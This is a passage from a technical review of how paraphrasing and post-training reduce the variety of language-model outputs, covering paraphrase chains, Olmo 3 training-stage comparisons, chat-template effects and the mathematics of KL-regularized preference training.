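Here Tᵢ is the text after round i, M is the number of rounds, and d is the edit distance between two texts, scaled so that identical texts have a distance of 0. A perfect two-step cycle has a τ of 1. In English, τ ranged from 0.60 for Llama 3 70B to 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o at 0.81 and GPT-4o-mini at 0.83.

A high score alone does not establish a cycle, because a model that changed one word per round would also score close to 1. Comparing every round with every other gives stronger evidence. Even-numbered rounds resembled each other, as did odd-numbered rounds, while neighbouring rounds differed more. The strength of this pattern varies a lot. At a score of 0.60, texts two rounds apart have an average edit distance of 0.40, so the repetition is only loose.

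One of the published chains, which starts from a paragraph praising Australia, illustrates the alternation. The first paraphrase mentions "fair compensation" and "stunning landscapes", the second has "fair pay" and "breathtaking landscapes", and the wording alternates between these two pairs for all seven rounds shown. The original ends by calling Australia the best country in the world, but the seventh paraphrase calls it only one of the most remarkable places on Earth. The choice of synonyms, which paraphrasing is supposed to vary, follows a fixed pattern while the meaning drifts.

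Wang and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is the inverse of the geometric average probability per token. A perplexity of 1 would mean complete certainty. Perplexity fell over successive rounds of paraphrasing. The perplexity of the reverse step, from each paraphrase back to the text before it, started higher and fell to about the same level. In a test on paragraphs, GPT-4o-mini had a perplexity of 1.19, or a probability of about 84 per cent per token. At that average, a particular twelve-token passage has roughly a 12 per cent chance of coming out word for word. That is a strong preference for one wording out of thousands, but far from certainty. The chance is probably somewhat lower in ordinary sampling, since each round of the experiment passed on the most probable of ten candidates.

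The candidates within a round also became more alike. Their Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a set contains and equals 1 when all of them are identical, fell along with perplexity. Of the results from these chains, this comes closest to a test of repeated sampling, because it compares several answers to the same prompt. But the researchers say they generated the candidates with beam search, which looks for the most probable texts and so tends to return near-copies. Also, by the later rounds the model was paraphrasing its own high-probability wording, not a sentence by a human writer.

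### Attempts to break the cycle

The researchers tried several ways of disturbing the process, this time on paragraphs. The table gives τ for the interventions with published scores:

| Intervention | τ without it | τ with it |
|---|---|---|
| A long prompt demanding varied words and sentence structures | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Replacing words with synonyms in 5% of the text after each round | 0.77 | 0.73 |
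| Inserting or deleting words in 5% of the text | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Swapping words in 5% of the text | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Substituting synonyms had the least effect, which makes sense if the model is mostly exchanging synonyms anyway. Randomly swapping the order of words had a larger effect, but it also makes the text worse, so it is useful only as a test of the cycle. The long prompt was the most practical of the four. With it, texts two rounds apart had an edit distance of 0.33, compared with 0.68 for a direct paraphrase, so the cycle was weaker but still easy to see.

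Choosing at random among four short prompts did not remove the cycle, but this was a weak test because the prompts, which asked the model to paraphrase, rephrase, rewrite or polish the text, meant nearly the same thing. Raising GPT-4o-mini's temperature from 0.6 to as high as 1.5 increased the differences between rounds, but the outputs still alternated. Higher temperatures produced nonsense.

Alternating between GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B didn't break the cycle either. The text became increasingly predictable to Llama 3 8B even when other models had written it. Models from different companies apparently tend toward some of the same wording, so switching models may add less variety than one would expect.

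When the researchers showed the model the previous text as well as the current one and required the next paraphrase to differ from both, the chain settled into a cycle of three texts. The easiest way for the model to satisfy the instruction was to return to the most recent wording that the prompt did not rule out. Prompts that include only a short history may therefore fail to prevent repetition.

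Passing on a randomly chosen candidate at each round, instead of the most probable one, reduced the alternation with little loss of meaning. Choosing the least probable candidate also reduced it but lost more meaning. Some of the original alternation therefore came from always selecting the most probable candidate.

### What happens when the chain samples freely

*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* used ordinary sampling without that selection step, and its chains varied much more. GPT-4o-mini rephrased 150 sentences from each of three collections (book summaries, film scripts and news) at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9. Over 50 rounds, it produced an average of 24 to 31 distinct sentences per chain, depending on the collection. Over 500 rounds, the average was 104 to 163, and at least 66 per cent of chains still produced a new sentence in the last 50 rounds. Only 5 to 11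 per cent of chains had narrowed to three forms or fewer by then.

These counts exaggerate the variety because any difference, even a changed comma, makes a new sentence. They also don't show how unevenly the sentences were distributed. The researchers estimate that about ten recurring sentences made up between 62 and 74 per cent of a typical chain. The rest consisted of many forms that rarely came back. This is the same pattern as in the earlier example of a model with one common wording and ten rare ones.

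Longer starting sentences usually led to more distinct outputs. For GPT-4o-mini the correlation was 0.64 on book summaries, but only 0.23 on film scripts. Short sentences could get stuck. In one published chain, Qwen2.5-7B changed "We begin with a prologue" to "We start with a prologue", then changed it back. The published rounds, up to the fiftieth, all fit a strict alternation between the two. If the unpublished rounds did too, the chain comes close to a real repeated-sampling test, with 25 draws from each of two prompts and each prompt giving the same answer every time.

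Top-p sampling at 0.9 probably contributed to the low variety of paraphrases, because when one token has a probability of at least 90%, it removes all the others. A five-word sentence also has fewer good paraphrases than most.

With the same sentence and settings, Llama 3.1 8B lengthened the sentence instead of getting stuck. By round 50, it had added claims that weren't in the original: the prologue was "offering essential background information", establishing the setting and laying a solid foundation for later events. Counting distinct strings would make Llama look far more varied than Qwen, although much of Llama's variety came from invented content.

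Longer texts can hide repetition of this kind. When GPT-4o-mini rephrased whole paragraphs, it rarely repeated a full paragraph word for word, but it did repeat single sentences. In one of the most extreme cases, "Just as she is about to leave, the Westons arrive in their carriage" appeared 33 times in a run of 50 rounds.

### Light edits in Vietnamese

*VWEN* (Nguyen, 2026) studied how much a paraphrase changes the original sentence. Nguyen further trained copies of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model from Alibaba, on several sets of Vietnamese examples. Each copy then paraphrased the same sentences twice, once with small changes and once with large ones. A divergence score from 0 to 1 combined changes in grammar with changes in syllables. Paraphrases with small changes had to score at most 0.205, and those with large changes at least 0.435. A separate model checked whether the meaning had stayed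 the same.

When asked for small changes, the trained models made similar light edits. For the question "In which year did the Sui dynasty collapse?", four of the six replaced "collapse" with "end" and changed almost nothing else, and two of those four outputs were identical. Two models with different training data also returned the same paraphrase of a sentence about the film director Joss Whedon.

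The models also agreed when asked for large changes, where agreement is less expected. All six began their new version of the Sui question with the Vietnamese for "which year", and two again wrote the same sentence. This is one example, and some agreement was likely because all six models had the same starting point. Still, it fits the earlier evidence that paraphrases vary least at the opening.

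Nguyen used greedy decoding, with one output per request. His examples therefore show that related models produce the same paraphrase, but not how much probability each model assigns to it.

When asked for large changes that kept the meaning, the original Qwen model succeeded only 8 per cent of the time, and sometimes it copied the sentence unchanged. The models given extra training succeeded 46 to 71 per cent of the time, so a few thousand suitable examples were enough to move even a very small model away from light editing. The same score defined a "large" change in both the training data and the test, which probably inflates the results of the models trained on the most carefully selected data.

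Nguyen found that the original model turned 23 per cent of questions into statements, usually by answering them, much as Falcon had done with the bank sentences. The meaning check accepted 38 per cent of these failures, and 60 to 68 per cent of those from models trained on a dataset with almost no questions. An automatic count of valid wordings could therefore include many answers, which would make a model that misunderstands the task look more varied.

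### How much of the claim is measured

Researchers have measured how paraphrases repeat exactly across lists, how they alternate in chains, and a shared tendency to make certain light edits. They have not measured what share of separate single requests produce the same paraphrase, apart from what can be worked out from chains like Qwen's. None of these experiments compared a chat model with its own base model on paraphrasing. Nguyen's "base" is the released Qwen model before his own training, and it could already follow instructions. For paraphrasing, the claims that one completion often dominates and that post-training is the reason are both inferences from other tasks.

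Those tasks provide plenty of support, but most of it concerns meaning rather than wording. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 outputs per prompt and found that the effective number of different outputs fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 after full post-training. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested 42 models on 30 open-ended prompts, collecting 20 replies per model to each prompt at temperature 1. Replies to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.82. Both figures come from sentence embeddings, which mainly reflect meaning, so neither can be applied to paraphrasing.

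Evidence about exact answers applies better to paraphrasing, and it is mixed. Repetition is strongest when the prompt asks for a single word or category, and some chat models then give the same answer nearly every time. But Jang and colleagues also asked Llama 3.1 8B five open survey questions, 200 times each at temperature 1. The entropy of its answers was between 3.35 and 4.81 nats, equivalent to roughly 29 to 123 equally common answers, so the model had plainly not collapsed on those questions. A paraphrase is more constrained than an opinion about the country's most important problem and less constrained than a choice between A and B, so how often a model repeats a paraphrase probably falls between these cases and depends on the model and the sentence.

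If one wording really has a 54 per cent share, the missing experiment would need only a hundred calls to estimate that share to within about ten percentage points. A fair comparison with the base model is harder, because the base model needs a few worked examples in its prompt before it will paraphrase. The chat model would have to receive the same examples, since they also narrow the output distribution.

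## Which training stages reduce variety

The debate over which training stage reduces variety began with text-davinci-002, a model OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. In 2022 a researcher noticed that it gave nearly the same reply each time to the question "Are bugs real?", even at temperature 1. It replied that there is no one answer to this question, and many of the reply's tokens had a probability above 99 per cent. When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, whereas the older base model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. The researcher called this lack of variety mode collapse and attributed it to RLHF, which nearly everyone assumed OpenAI had used.

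The best-known example of collapse attributed to RLHF came from text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained with supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. Only its successor, text-davinci-003, was trained with RLHF. RLHF may still have contributed indirectly, because the top-rated outputs came from a mix of earlier models. If some of those had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have learned their lack of variety by imitating them.

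In 2023 another group compared both models with code-davinci-002, the base model they were actually built on. The RLHF model's answers did not cluster on 97. On one prompt the base model had the lowest entropy of the three, and no model consistently had the lowest across four prompts asking for random numbers. The group argued that RLHF should, if anything, reduce variety less than fine-tuning does, because it usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

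Critics objected that little can be learned about longer texts from the entropy of a single number. They cited an anecdote from OpenAI about a model trained too hard towards positive sentiment, which steered every story towards a wedding party. Each word along the way could be quite uncertain, so token entropies might look normal. One critic also found it much harder to get different kinds of poetry from text-davinci-003 than from text-davinci-002. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 later showed that post-training made that model's probabilities more extreme and less reliable.

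A handful of prompts were too few to settle this, and OpenAI had not released the training data or the intermediate models. A better test needs a model family whose developers published a version from every training stage.

### Following one model family through training

Olmo 3 is such a family, and Karouzos and colleagues used it to trace where variety disappears. They compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on 15 tasks, drawing 16 outputs per prompt at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. All the versions descend from one base model, along three routes:

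- Think models learn to write out their reasoning before answering. Their fine-tuning data consists of about 2.3 million worked answers from only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning follow.
- Instruct models answer directly. Their training starts from the fine-tuned Think model and adds about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, with the reasoning removed. DPO and reinforcement learning follow here too.
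- RL-Zero models skip fine-tuning and DPO, and go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The table shows how much semantic diversity each stage removed or restored, as a percentage of the base model's diversity. XSum and CNN/DailyMail contain news articles to summarise, WritingPrompts contains story prompts, and WildBench contains requests from real users.

| Task | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: RL | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RL |
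|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | −38 | −23 | −5 |
| XSum | −80 | −6 | +6 | −37 | −44 | 0 |
| CNN/DailyMail | −70 | −8 | +11 | −20 | −53 | −1 |
| WritingPrompts | −56 | −6 | −1 | −49 | −9 | −4 |
| WildBench | −52 | −2 | +6 | −61 | −2 | −1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −64 | −6 | 0 | −39 | +21 | −37 |

The Think and Instruct models keep similar shares of the base model's diversity, 38 and 34 per cent, but they lose the rest at different stages. Think models lose almost all of it during fine-tuning, so DPO removes little more. Instruct models have more diversity left when DPO begins.

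The −38 for Instruct fine-tuning is relative to the base model. This stage starts from the fine-tuned Think model, which has about 38 per cent of the base model's diversity, and ends with about 62 per cent. A second round of fine-tuning on broader data therefore restored variety on average, although on WildBench it removed a little more. Supervised fine-tuning evidently does not reduce variety by a fixed amount.

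Karouzos and colleagues think the number of teacher models matters most, because two related models can supply only a limited range of answers to imitate. That is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in subject matter and in whether they include reasoning. A cleaner test would use the same requests and change only the number of models answering them.

RL-Zero models kept 93 per cent of the base model's diversity on average, but this is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety, because most of them behaved much like the base model. They solved between 50 and 61 per cent of the GSM8K problems on a single attempt, compared with 56 per cent for the base model and 93 per cent for the finished Think model. Their stories won about half of the comparisons with the base model's.

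The sampling settings make the overall losses look slightly smaller than they are. Olmo's developers recommend temperature 1 for the base model, and at 0.6 its semantic diversity is about 11 per cent lower. This difference is small compared with the losses from post-training.

### The answer changes with the task and the measure

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, attribute most of the loss of variety to fine-tuning or to something before it. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions from Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models, including versions with 32 and 70 billion parameters. After fine-tuning, the average similarity between answers to the same question was already above 0.7 for most questions, on a scale where 1 means identical embeddings. DPO and reinforcement learning raised it only modestly. The questions with the most similar answers after fine-tuning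 nearly always had the most similar answers at the end of training too.

The two studies mostly agree where their tasks are alike, despite the large DPO losses in the Instruct models. On WildBench and WritingPrompts, which are also open-ended, fine-tuning caused most of the Instruct models' loss of variety. DPO caused the larger share on news summaries, where the output has to stay close to a given text. Paraphrasing is more like summarising than like answering an open question. If DPO affects paraphrasing and summarising similarly, preference training could reduce the variety of paraphrases more than the results on open questions suggest, at least in models trained like Olmo 3 Instruct.

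For stories, the evidence conflicts. In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) followed two earlier 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo and OLMo 2, through their training stages, using 50 stories for each of 53 prompts at temperature 1. DPO reduced diversity the most, fine-tuning reduced it less, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards had little effect. The WritingPrompts row above shows the opposite pattern, although both sets of prompts come from the same collection of Reddit posts.

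The way the stories began may be part of the explanation. Base models often failed to write a story at all, so Peeperkorn and colleagues started each one with the first 20 tokens of a different human-written story. This kept the comparison fair, but it meant that the 50 prompts differed and that no model chose its own opening. Chat models vary least in their openings, so if most of the reduction in variety from fine-tuning happens there, this design would hide much of it.

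Yang measured the branching factor of OLMo 2 models on story writing. In the 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning reduced it by 42 per cent and DPO by 21 per cent. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO had the larger effect, reducing it by 26 per cent compared with 15 per cent for fine-tuning. A ranking of stages from one model may therefore not hold even for a larger model in the same family.

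Yang also examined a public training pipeline with several kinds of preference training, and these results bear more directly on the 2022 dispute. After fine-tuning, the branching factor was 2.35. DPO, which learns directly from preference pairs, lowered it to 2.17, and PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm usually used for RLHF, lowered it to 2.19, so the choice between them made almost no difference in this pipeline. Iterative DPO, which repeats DPO in rounds, lowered it less.

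### Does fine-tuning create favourites or expose them?

Fortier and colleagues then tested whether fine-tuning puts the favourite answers into a model or only brings out ones already there. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the five topics they would later test: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. They then asked the model for 100 metaphors on each topic. It had a clear favourite image for every topic except hope.

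Next, they added one metaphor per topic to the training data. When the added metaphor used the model's most common image for that topic, the image appeared in 48 to 92 per cent of the metaphors the model then wrote, compared with only 1 to 12 per cent when it used the sixth most common image. The model did not adopt implausible metaphors at all. After training on a line that compared time to a sandwich, it still called time a river in 48 per cent of its answers.

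Their follow-up experiment shows that fine-tuning can introduce a new preference, though this takes much more repetition than amplifying an existing one. The model learned the implausible metaphor for time once the training data contained five to seven copies of it. Their conclusion that fine-tuning can only amplify preferences is therefore too strong. Commercial fine-tuning sets can hold millions of examples, and some answers surely recur in them more than seven times.

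The base models also repeated particular metaphors with some prompts. Their completions varied when the opening was just "Here is a metaphor about time". When Fortier and colleagues put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of it, 87 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's completions called time a river, and 85 per cent of Olmo 3 7B's called it a thief. The effect was much weaker for nostalgia, where the most common image appeared in 16 to 31 per cent of completions, depending on the model.

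This makes it harder to measure how much variety post-training removes. If a base model writes varied metaphors under one prompt and repeats itself under another, the measured loss depends on which prompt is the baseline. A base model might likewise have a favourite paraphrase that appears only when the prompt looks like the start of an assistant's reply. Some base models, including Olmo 3, have also already seen instruction data, so prompting them with "Sure! Happy to help." is a weaker test of ordinary pretraining than it appears.

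### Switching off the reasoning

Think models might give similar answers because the reasoning they write first reaches the same conclusion each time. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty reasoning section at the start of each reply, so the model had to answer immediately. They measured only the final answers, both with and without reasoning.

Switching the reasoning off lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and 32 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and variety hardly recovered on most tasks. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety comes from the trained weights rather than from reasoning before answering.

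Their figures for summaries do not fit that conclusion. When the finished Think model answered without reasoning, the average semantic distance between its summaries rose from 0.16 to 0.32 for Reddit posts, from 0.09 to 0.22 for CNN/DailyMail and from 0.09 to 0.17 for XSum. On the other twelve tasks it rose by less than 0.05 or fell. Some of the extra variety was certainly unwelcome, because quality fell too. A judge model rated 98 per cent of the CNN/DailyMail summaries better than the reference summary with reasoning, but only 50 per cent without it. On XSum the share fell from 96 to 74 per cent. The diversity score covers good and bad summaries together, so it is unclear whether the good ones also became more varied.

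### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers

The same problem affects every comparison with a base model. Wrong answers are often wrong in different ways, so a model that makes fewer mistakes will seem less diverse even if it has lost no useful variety. On GSM8K, the base model got about 8.5 of its 16 answers right, and the post-trained models got about 15.

For the six tasks whose answers a program can check, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity twice, among all 16 outputs and among only the correct ones. If diversity declines just as much among the correct outputs, the model gives a narrower range of correct answers after post-training. If the decline disappears, post-training has only removed errors.

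The share of the decline in diversity that reflects real narrowing varies widely by task. It is an estimated 83 per cent on IFEval, which tests whether a reply obeys instructions about its format, and roughly 60 per cent in mathematics. On HumanEval it is below 10 per cent, so nearly all of the apparent loss there came from eliminating programs that did not work. The HumanEval figure needs caution, because diversity among correct answers can only be computed for problems with at least two correct answers. The base model rarely solved HumanEval problems, so its diversity was measured on a small and probably easy subset.

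The semantic distance among all of a model's outputs can hide a loss of variety among the correct ones, as it did for one of the RL-Zero models. After longer training on code, the model's success rate on HumanEval rose from under 2 per cent to 66 per cent, while the distance among all its outputs stayed at about the base model's level. Among its correct programs, the distance was 0.07, compared with 0.12 for the base model. Zhou and Li found a similar pattern in number puzzles, where reinforcement learning raised accuracy but the model stopped finding many of the valid solutions.

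Nobody has made this division for paraphrases, where the equivalent of a correct answer would be an output that keeps the original meaning.

### When meaning narrows but wording does not

Post-training reduced the semantic diversity of the Olmo 3 models' outputs but not, on average, their lexical diversity. Fortier and colleagues similarly noticed that different answers to the same open question often read like paraphrases of one another, so models can apparently paraphrase quite well without being asked to.

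The results for individual tasks are less encouraging for paraphrasing than that average. Lexical diversity fell in both finished models, Think and Instruct, on five of the fifteen tasks: XSum, GSM8K, algebra problems and two sets of programming problems. On XSum, it dropped from 0.67 in the base model to 0.59 in the Think model and 0.48 in the Instruct model, and every stage of Instruct training lowered it further. In most of these five tasks, the input determines much of what the output must contain, as it does in paraphrasing. The two other summarising tasks are exceptions, since lexical diversity rose on both.

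Other studies also found that wording became less varied. Fortier and colleagues report that answers grew more alike in both word overlap and semantic similarity from one stage of post-training to the next. They did not include base models in that comparison, so it cannot show how fine-tuning initially changed the wording.

*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) reports nearly the opposite of the Olmo pattern. Fine-tuning a model on people's comments about student essays made the *kinds* of feedback more varied, but within each kind the model used a smaller and more repetitive vocabulary. It also exaggerated the human habit of asking questions, which appeared in 41.5 per cent of its comments and 27 per cent of the human ones. Fine-tuning can evidently increase or reduce variety in both meaning and wording, depending on the data.

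The lexical diversity results on short, constrained outputs are the most relevant to one-sentence paraphrases, where only the wording can vary, and these results are mixed. A model could score well for lexical diversity on long stories and still keep returning the same paraphrase, because a short sentence has few places where a word can change.

Even measures of meaning can miss repetition that readers would notice. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* examined the emotional course of stories and their type of opening, and found that both remained repetitive in a model trained with methods designed to preserve diversity. For paraphrases, the corresponding test would be grammatical structure, because a set could contain many synonyms and still use the same construction every time.

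### The effect of the chat template

Some of the loss of variety depends on how the software formats the request. Chat software wraps the user's words in a template, with special markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's reply should start. Developers use the same markers throughout post-training, so the model learns to associate them with assistant-style answers.

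In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five instruction-tuned models the same requests with the full chat template and as bare text, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. They repeated one request, for a random news item, 1,024 times. The headlines were overwhelmingly about science with the template, but also covered sport, health and politics without it.

Across nine tasks and five models, the bare request, without the chat template, gave more diverse outputs in 41 of 45 comparisons. For Llama 3 8B, it raised the semantic distance between endings to the same short story from 0.19 to 0.38. Replacing the template's special markers with meaningless ones increased diversity only a little, and using the plain words "user" and "assistant" still gave less diverse outputs than the bare request. Token entropy was also lower with the template, particularly in the first steps of the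 reply, which fits the earlier evidence that chat models lose the most variety at the start.

Peeperkorn and colleagues found the same thing with stories. Their chat models wrote less varied stories when given a templated instruction than when asked to complete a text, but even the completions were less varied than the base models' stories, so the template accounts for part of the loss and the changed weights for the rest. Their study also proposes a sampling method that uses the base model's probabilities. In 2022, text-davinci-002 had already shown what may be the same effect. It chose random numbers fairly evenly when the prompt imitated a Python session, but much less evenly when the same code appeared inside a chat.

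Leaving out the template makes the answers worse. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model with the usual template markers, then tested it with and without them. Without the markers, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 39 to 24 per cent, and its score for following format instructions fell from 31 to 16 per cent. A reward model also scored its answers to general requests higher when the template was used. Some of the added diversity probably comes from the model behaving more like a base model and producing irrelevant text.

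A version trained without any markers matched or beat the templated model on both of those tests, and its answers to explanatory questions were more diverse, with a semantic distance of 0.59 compared with 0.46. But on two sets of short stories it gained very little, and stayed closer to the templated model than to the model trained with markers and tested without them. Some of the gain from a bare request must therefore come from the mismatch between training and use, not just from the absence of markers.

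None of the nine tasks was paraphrasing. The closest is probably CommonGen, which asks for a sentence containing a few given words, such as "hay", "eat" and "horse". Removing the template had less effect on CommonGen than on most of the other tasks. It raised semantic diversity by 5 to 30 per cent in four of the models and lowered it by 7 per cent in Llama 3 8B. When a request already fixes most of the content, removing the template seems to add little variety in meaning, although semantic diversity would not measure a wider choice of words.

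## Why training objectives favour one wording

Fine-tuning and preference training both reduced variety in the Olmo 3 models, and how much each stage contributed depended on the training route. Fine-tuning teaches a model to match the variety of answers in its examples, which is often small. Preference training can make a model use one wording almost every time, even if raters only slightly prefer it.

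### What supervised fine-tuning copies

SFT minimises cross-entropy. For each token of an example answer, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. Added up over the answer, this is the negative logarithm of the whole answer's probability. If the data contain several answers to the same request, and answer i makes up a share fᵢ of them, the average loss is

L = −Σᵢ fᵢ log pᵢ

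Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probability for each wording, pᵢ, equals that wording's frequency in the data, fᵢ, so minimising it does not by itself favour a single wording.

When a request has only one reference answer, the loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 1. Suppose the reference for the airline sentence is "Because of the storm, the airline cancelled all its evening flights." Raising its probability from 54 to 90 per cent lowers the loss from 0.62 to 0.11 nats. "The airline called off every flight that evening on account of the storm" is just as good, but any probability the model gives it raises the loss as much as the same probability given to nonsense.

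Models can still learn variety from single references, because datasets contain many similar requests. For example, a dataset might contain 1,000 sentences with one paraphrase each, where 600 paraphrases move the cause to the front, 300 only replace words and 100 do something else. If nothing in a sentence predicts which kind it will get, a model does best on new sentences by using the three kinds 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time. If one writer produced all the paraphrases and always moved the cause to the front, the model would do best by copying that habit.

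*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* tested this with synthetic stories labelled by topic. The researchers fine-tuned a 2.5-billion-parameter model on sets of about 200,000 stories, spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 topics. Training on fewer topics made the topics of the model's own stories less varied. In experiments on ordinary instruction data, models that fitted the data more closely wrote less varied stories, and adding more examples reduced variety further.

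In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger chat models wrote less varied ones. One suggested explanation is that a larger model fits a narrow dataset more tightly. This is plausible but probably incomplete, since the developers of those chat models also used preference training.

### Does fine-tuning always narrow?

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, conclude that loss of diversity is inherent in standard supervised fine-tuning. They fine-tuned six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on Alpaca, a set of instructions paired with example answers. On a set of short prompts, self-BLEU (the word overlap between answers to the same prompt) rose from 8–32 before fine-tuning to 36–47 after. On short stories, it rose for every model except Qwen3-8B, which had already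 gone through post-training and kept trying to reason step by step.

They attribute the decline to the model neglecting rare patterns in the fine-tuning data and forgetting some of what it learned in pretraining. Part of the increase in overlap is harmless, because the base models' more varied answers were also worse.

Skobelev and Fithian reached a different conclusion in September 2026. They measure the *collision probability*, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. R is the model's collision probability divided by that of the target population, so an R of 2 means the model offers half as many effective choices as people do. They show that, averaged over repeated training runs,

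E[R] = 1 + (variance + squared bias + 2 Σᵢ pᵢbᵢ) / C

where pᵢ is the target probability of answer i, bᵢ is the model's average error on it, and C is the target's collision probability. The first two terms in the brackets can never be negative, so they push towards too little variety. The third can have either sign. It is negative when the model gives too little probability to the answers that people give most often, as a model that starts out too random will.

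The variance term shows why small datasets are risky. Suppose people use two wordings equally often, and a model exactly copies the frequencies in a sample of n examples. Two of its answers then match with an average probability of 0.5 + 0.5/n. That is 51 per cent with fifty examples, 62.5 per cent with four and 100 per cent with one. The model's answers are therefore less varied than people's on average, even though it has no bias towards either wording.

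Skobelev and Fithian then fine-tuned four small chat models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Three of the models started with a median R between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started closest to the human level, but a little training made it worse, and its R rose to 2.2 on one survey before it recovered. After about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10 per cent of the human level on every survey. On programming problems, two models were initially more varied than human programmers and two less, and training moved all four closer to the human level.

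More data reduced variety in one set of experiments and restored it in another. Both results follow from the formula for L, because the model moves towards the spread of its training data, which was broad in the surveys and narrow in the instruction sets. SFT usually reduces variety when developers supply one polished answer per request, but the claim that it inherently does so is too strong.

The survey result is harder to apply to paraphrasing, because survey questions have a short list of options and thousands of people have answered them. Skobelev and Fithian also prove that the model's collision probability differs from the target's by at most the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and it adds up over tokens. An excess loss of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 0.12 nats over a twelve-token sentence,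 so the collision probability could be off by up to 35 percentage points. A model can therefore predict paraphrases quite well and still repeat itself far more than people do.

### How preference training magnifies small differences

Preference training usually balances two aims. The model should earn a high reward r(y) for its answers y, and it should stay close to a reference model, normally the fine-tuned model from the stage before. The quantity to maximise is

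J(π) = E[r(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ ref)

where π is the model in training, ref is the reference model, and β sets how much departing from the reference costs. The best possible solution has a simple form:

π*(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Written in terms of π*, the objective is β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximises the objective. DPO aims at the same optimum.

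GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, examine what this optimum looks like by comparing two answers, because Z then cancels out:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [ref(y₁) / ref(y₂)] × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β)

If two paraphrases earn the same reward, the exponential is 1 and their relative probabilities stay as they were in the reference model. If the rewards differ even slightly, a small β greatly magnifies the difference. The table shows the effect of a reward gap of 0.1 between two paraphrases that the reference model considers equally likely:

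| β | Factor by which the odds change | Final share of the preferred paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 0.001 | more than 10⁴³ | practically 100% |

A reward gap of 0.1 between two paraphrases may reflect almost no preference. Reward models usually use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends on the difference between their rewards. A gap of 0.1 means raters choose the higher-scoring paraphrase 52.5 per cent of the time. With β at 1, the trained model would reproduce that near-even split, but with β at 0.02 it would write the slightly preferred paraphrase 99 times out of 100.

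The reward can even reverse which paraphrase is more likely. If the reference model gives the higher-scoring paraphrase a probability of 1 per cent and the other 99 per cent, multiplying the odds by 148 raises the first to 60 per cent. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a β of 0.001 as common, though values of β are comparable only between training runs that scale their rewards the same way.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum but draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse because π* gives some probability to every answer the reference model can produce. That conclusion holds only if collapse means that the other answers have zero probability. An answer with a probability of one in 10⁴³ is still possible, but sampling will never produce it in practice.

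Reversing the order of the distributions in the KL penalty does not solve the problem either, though researchers often recommend it because they expect it to preserve more of the alternatives. KL divergence does depend on which distribution comes first, but GX-Chen and colleagues show that either order can have a varied or a concentrated optimum, depending mainly on β, the rewards and the reference probabilities.

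### Why equal rewards can still end in collapse

A reward based only on whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning would give every valid paraphrase the same score. According to the ratio formula, training should then preserve the reference model's spread among them. If fine-tuning has already narrowed that spread, equal rewards will not widen it.

In practice, training can narrow the range of outputs further. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number and 0 for anything else. They repeated this with several values of β and random seeds. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which it had favoured from the start.

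Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on the path that training takes. They analyse a simplified model that picks whole answers instead of tokens. At each step, an answer's score rises in proportion to its probability multiplied by the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and wrong answers make up the remaining 0.1. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the average reward is 0.9, so both correct answers exceed it by 0.1. The products are 0.06 for the more common answer and 0.03 for the other, so the more common answer's score rises twice as fast only because the model already produces it twice as often.

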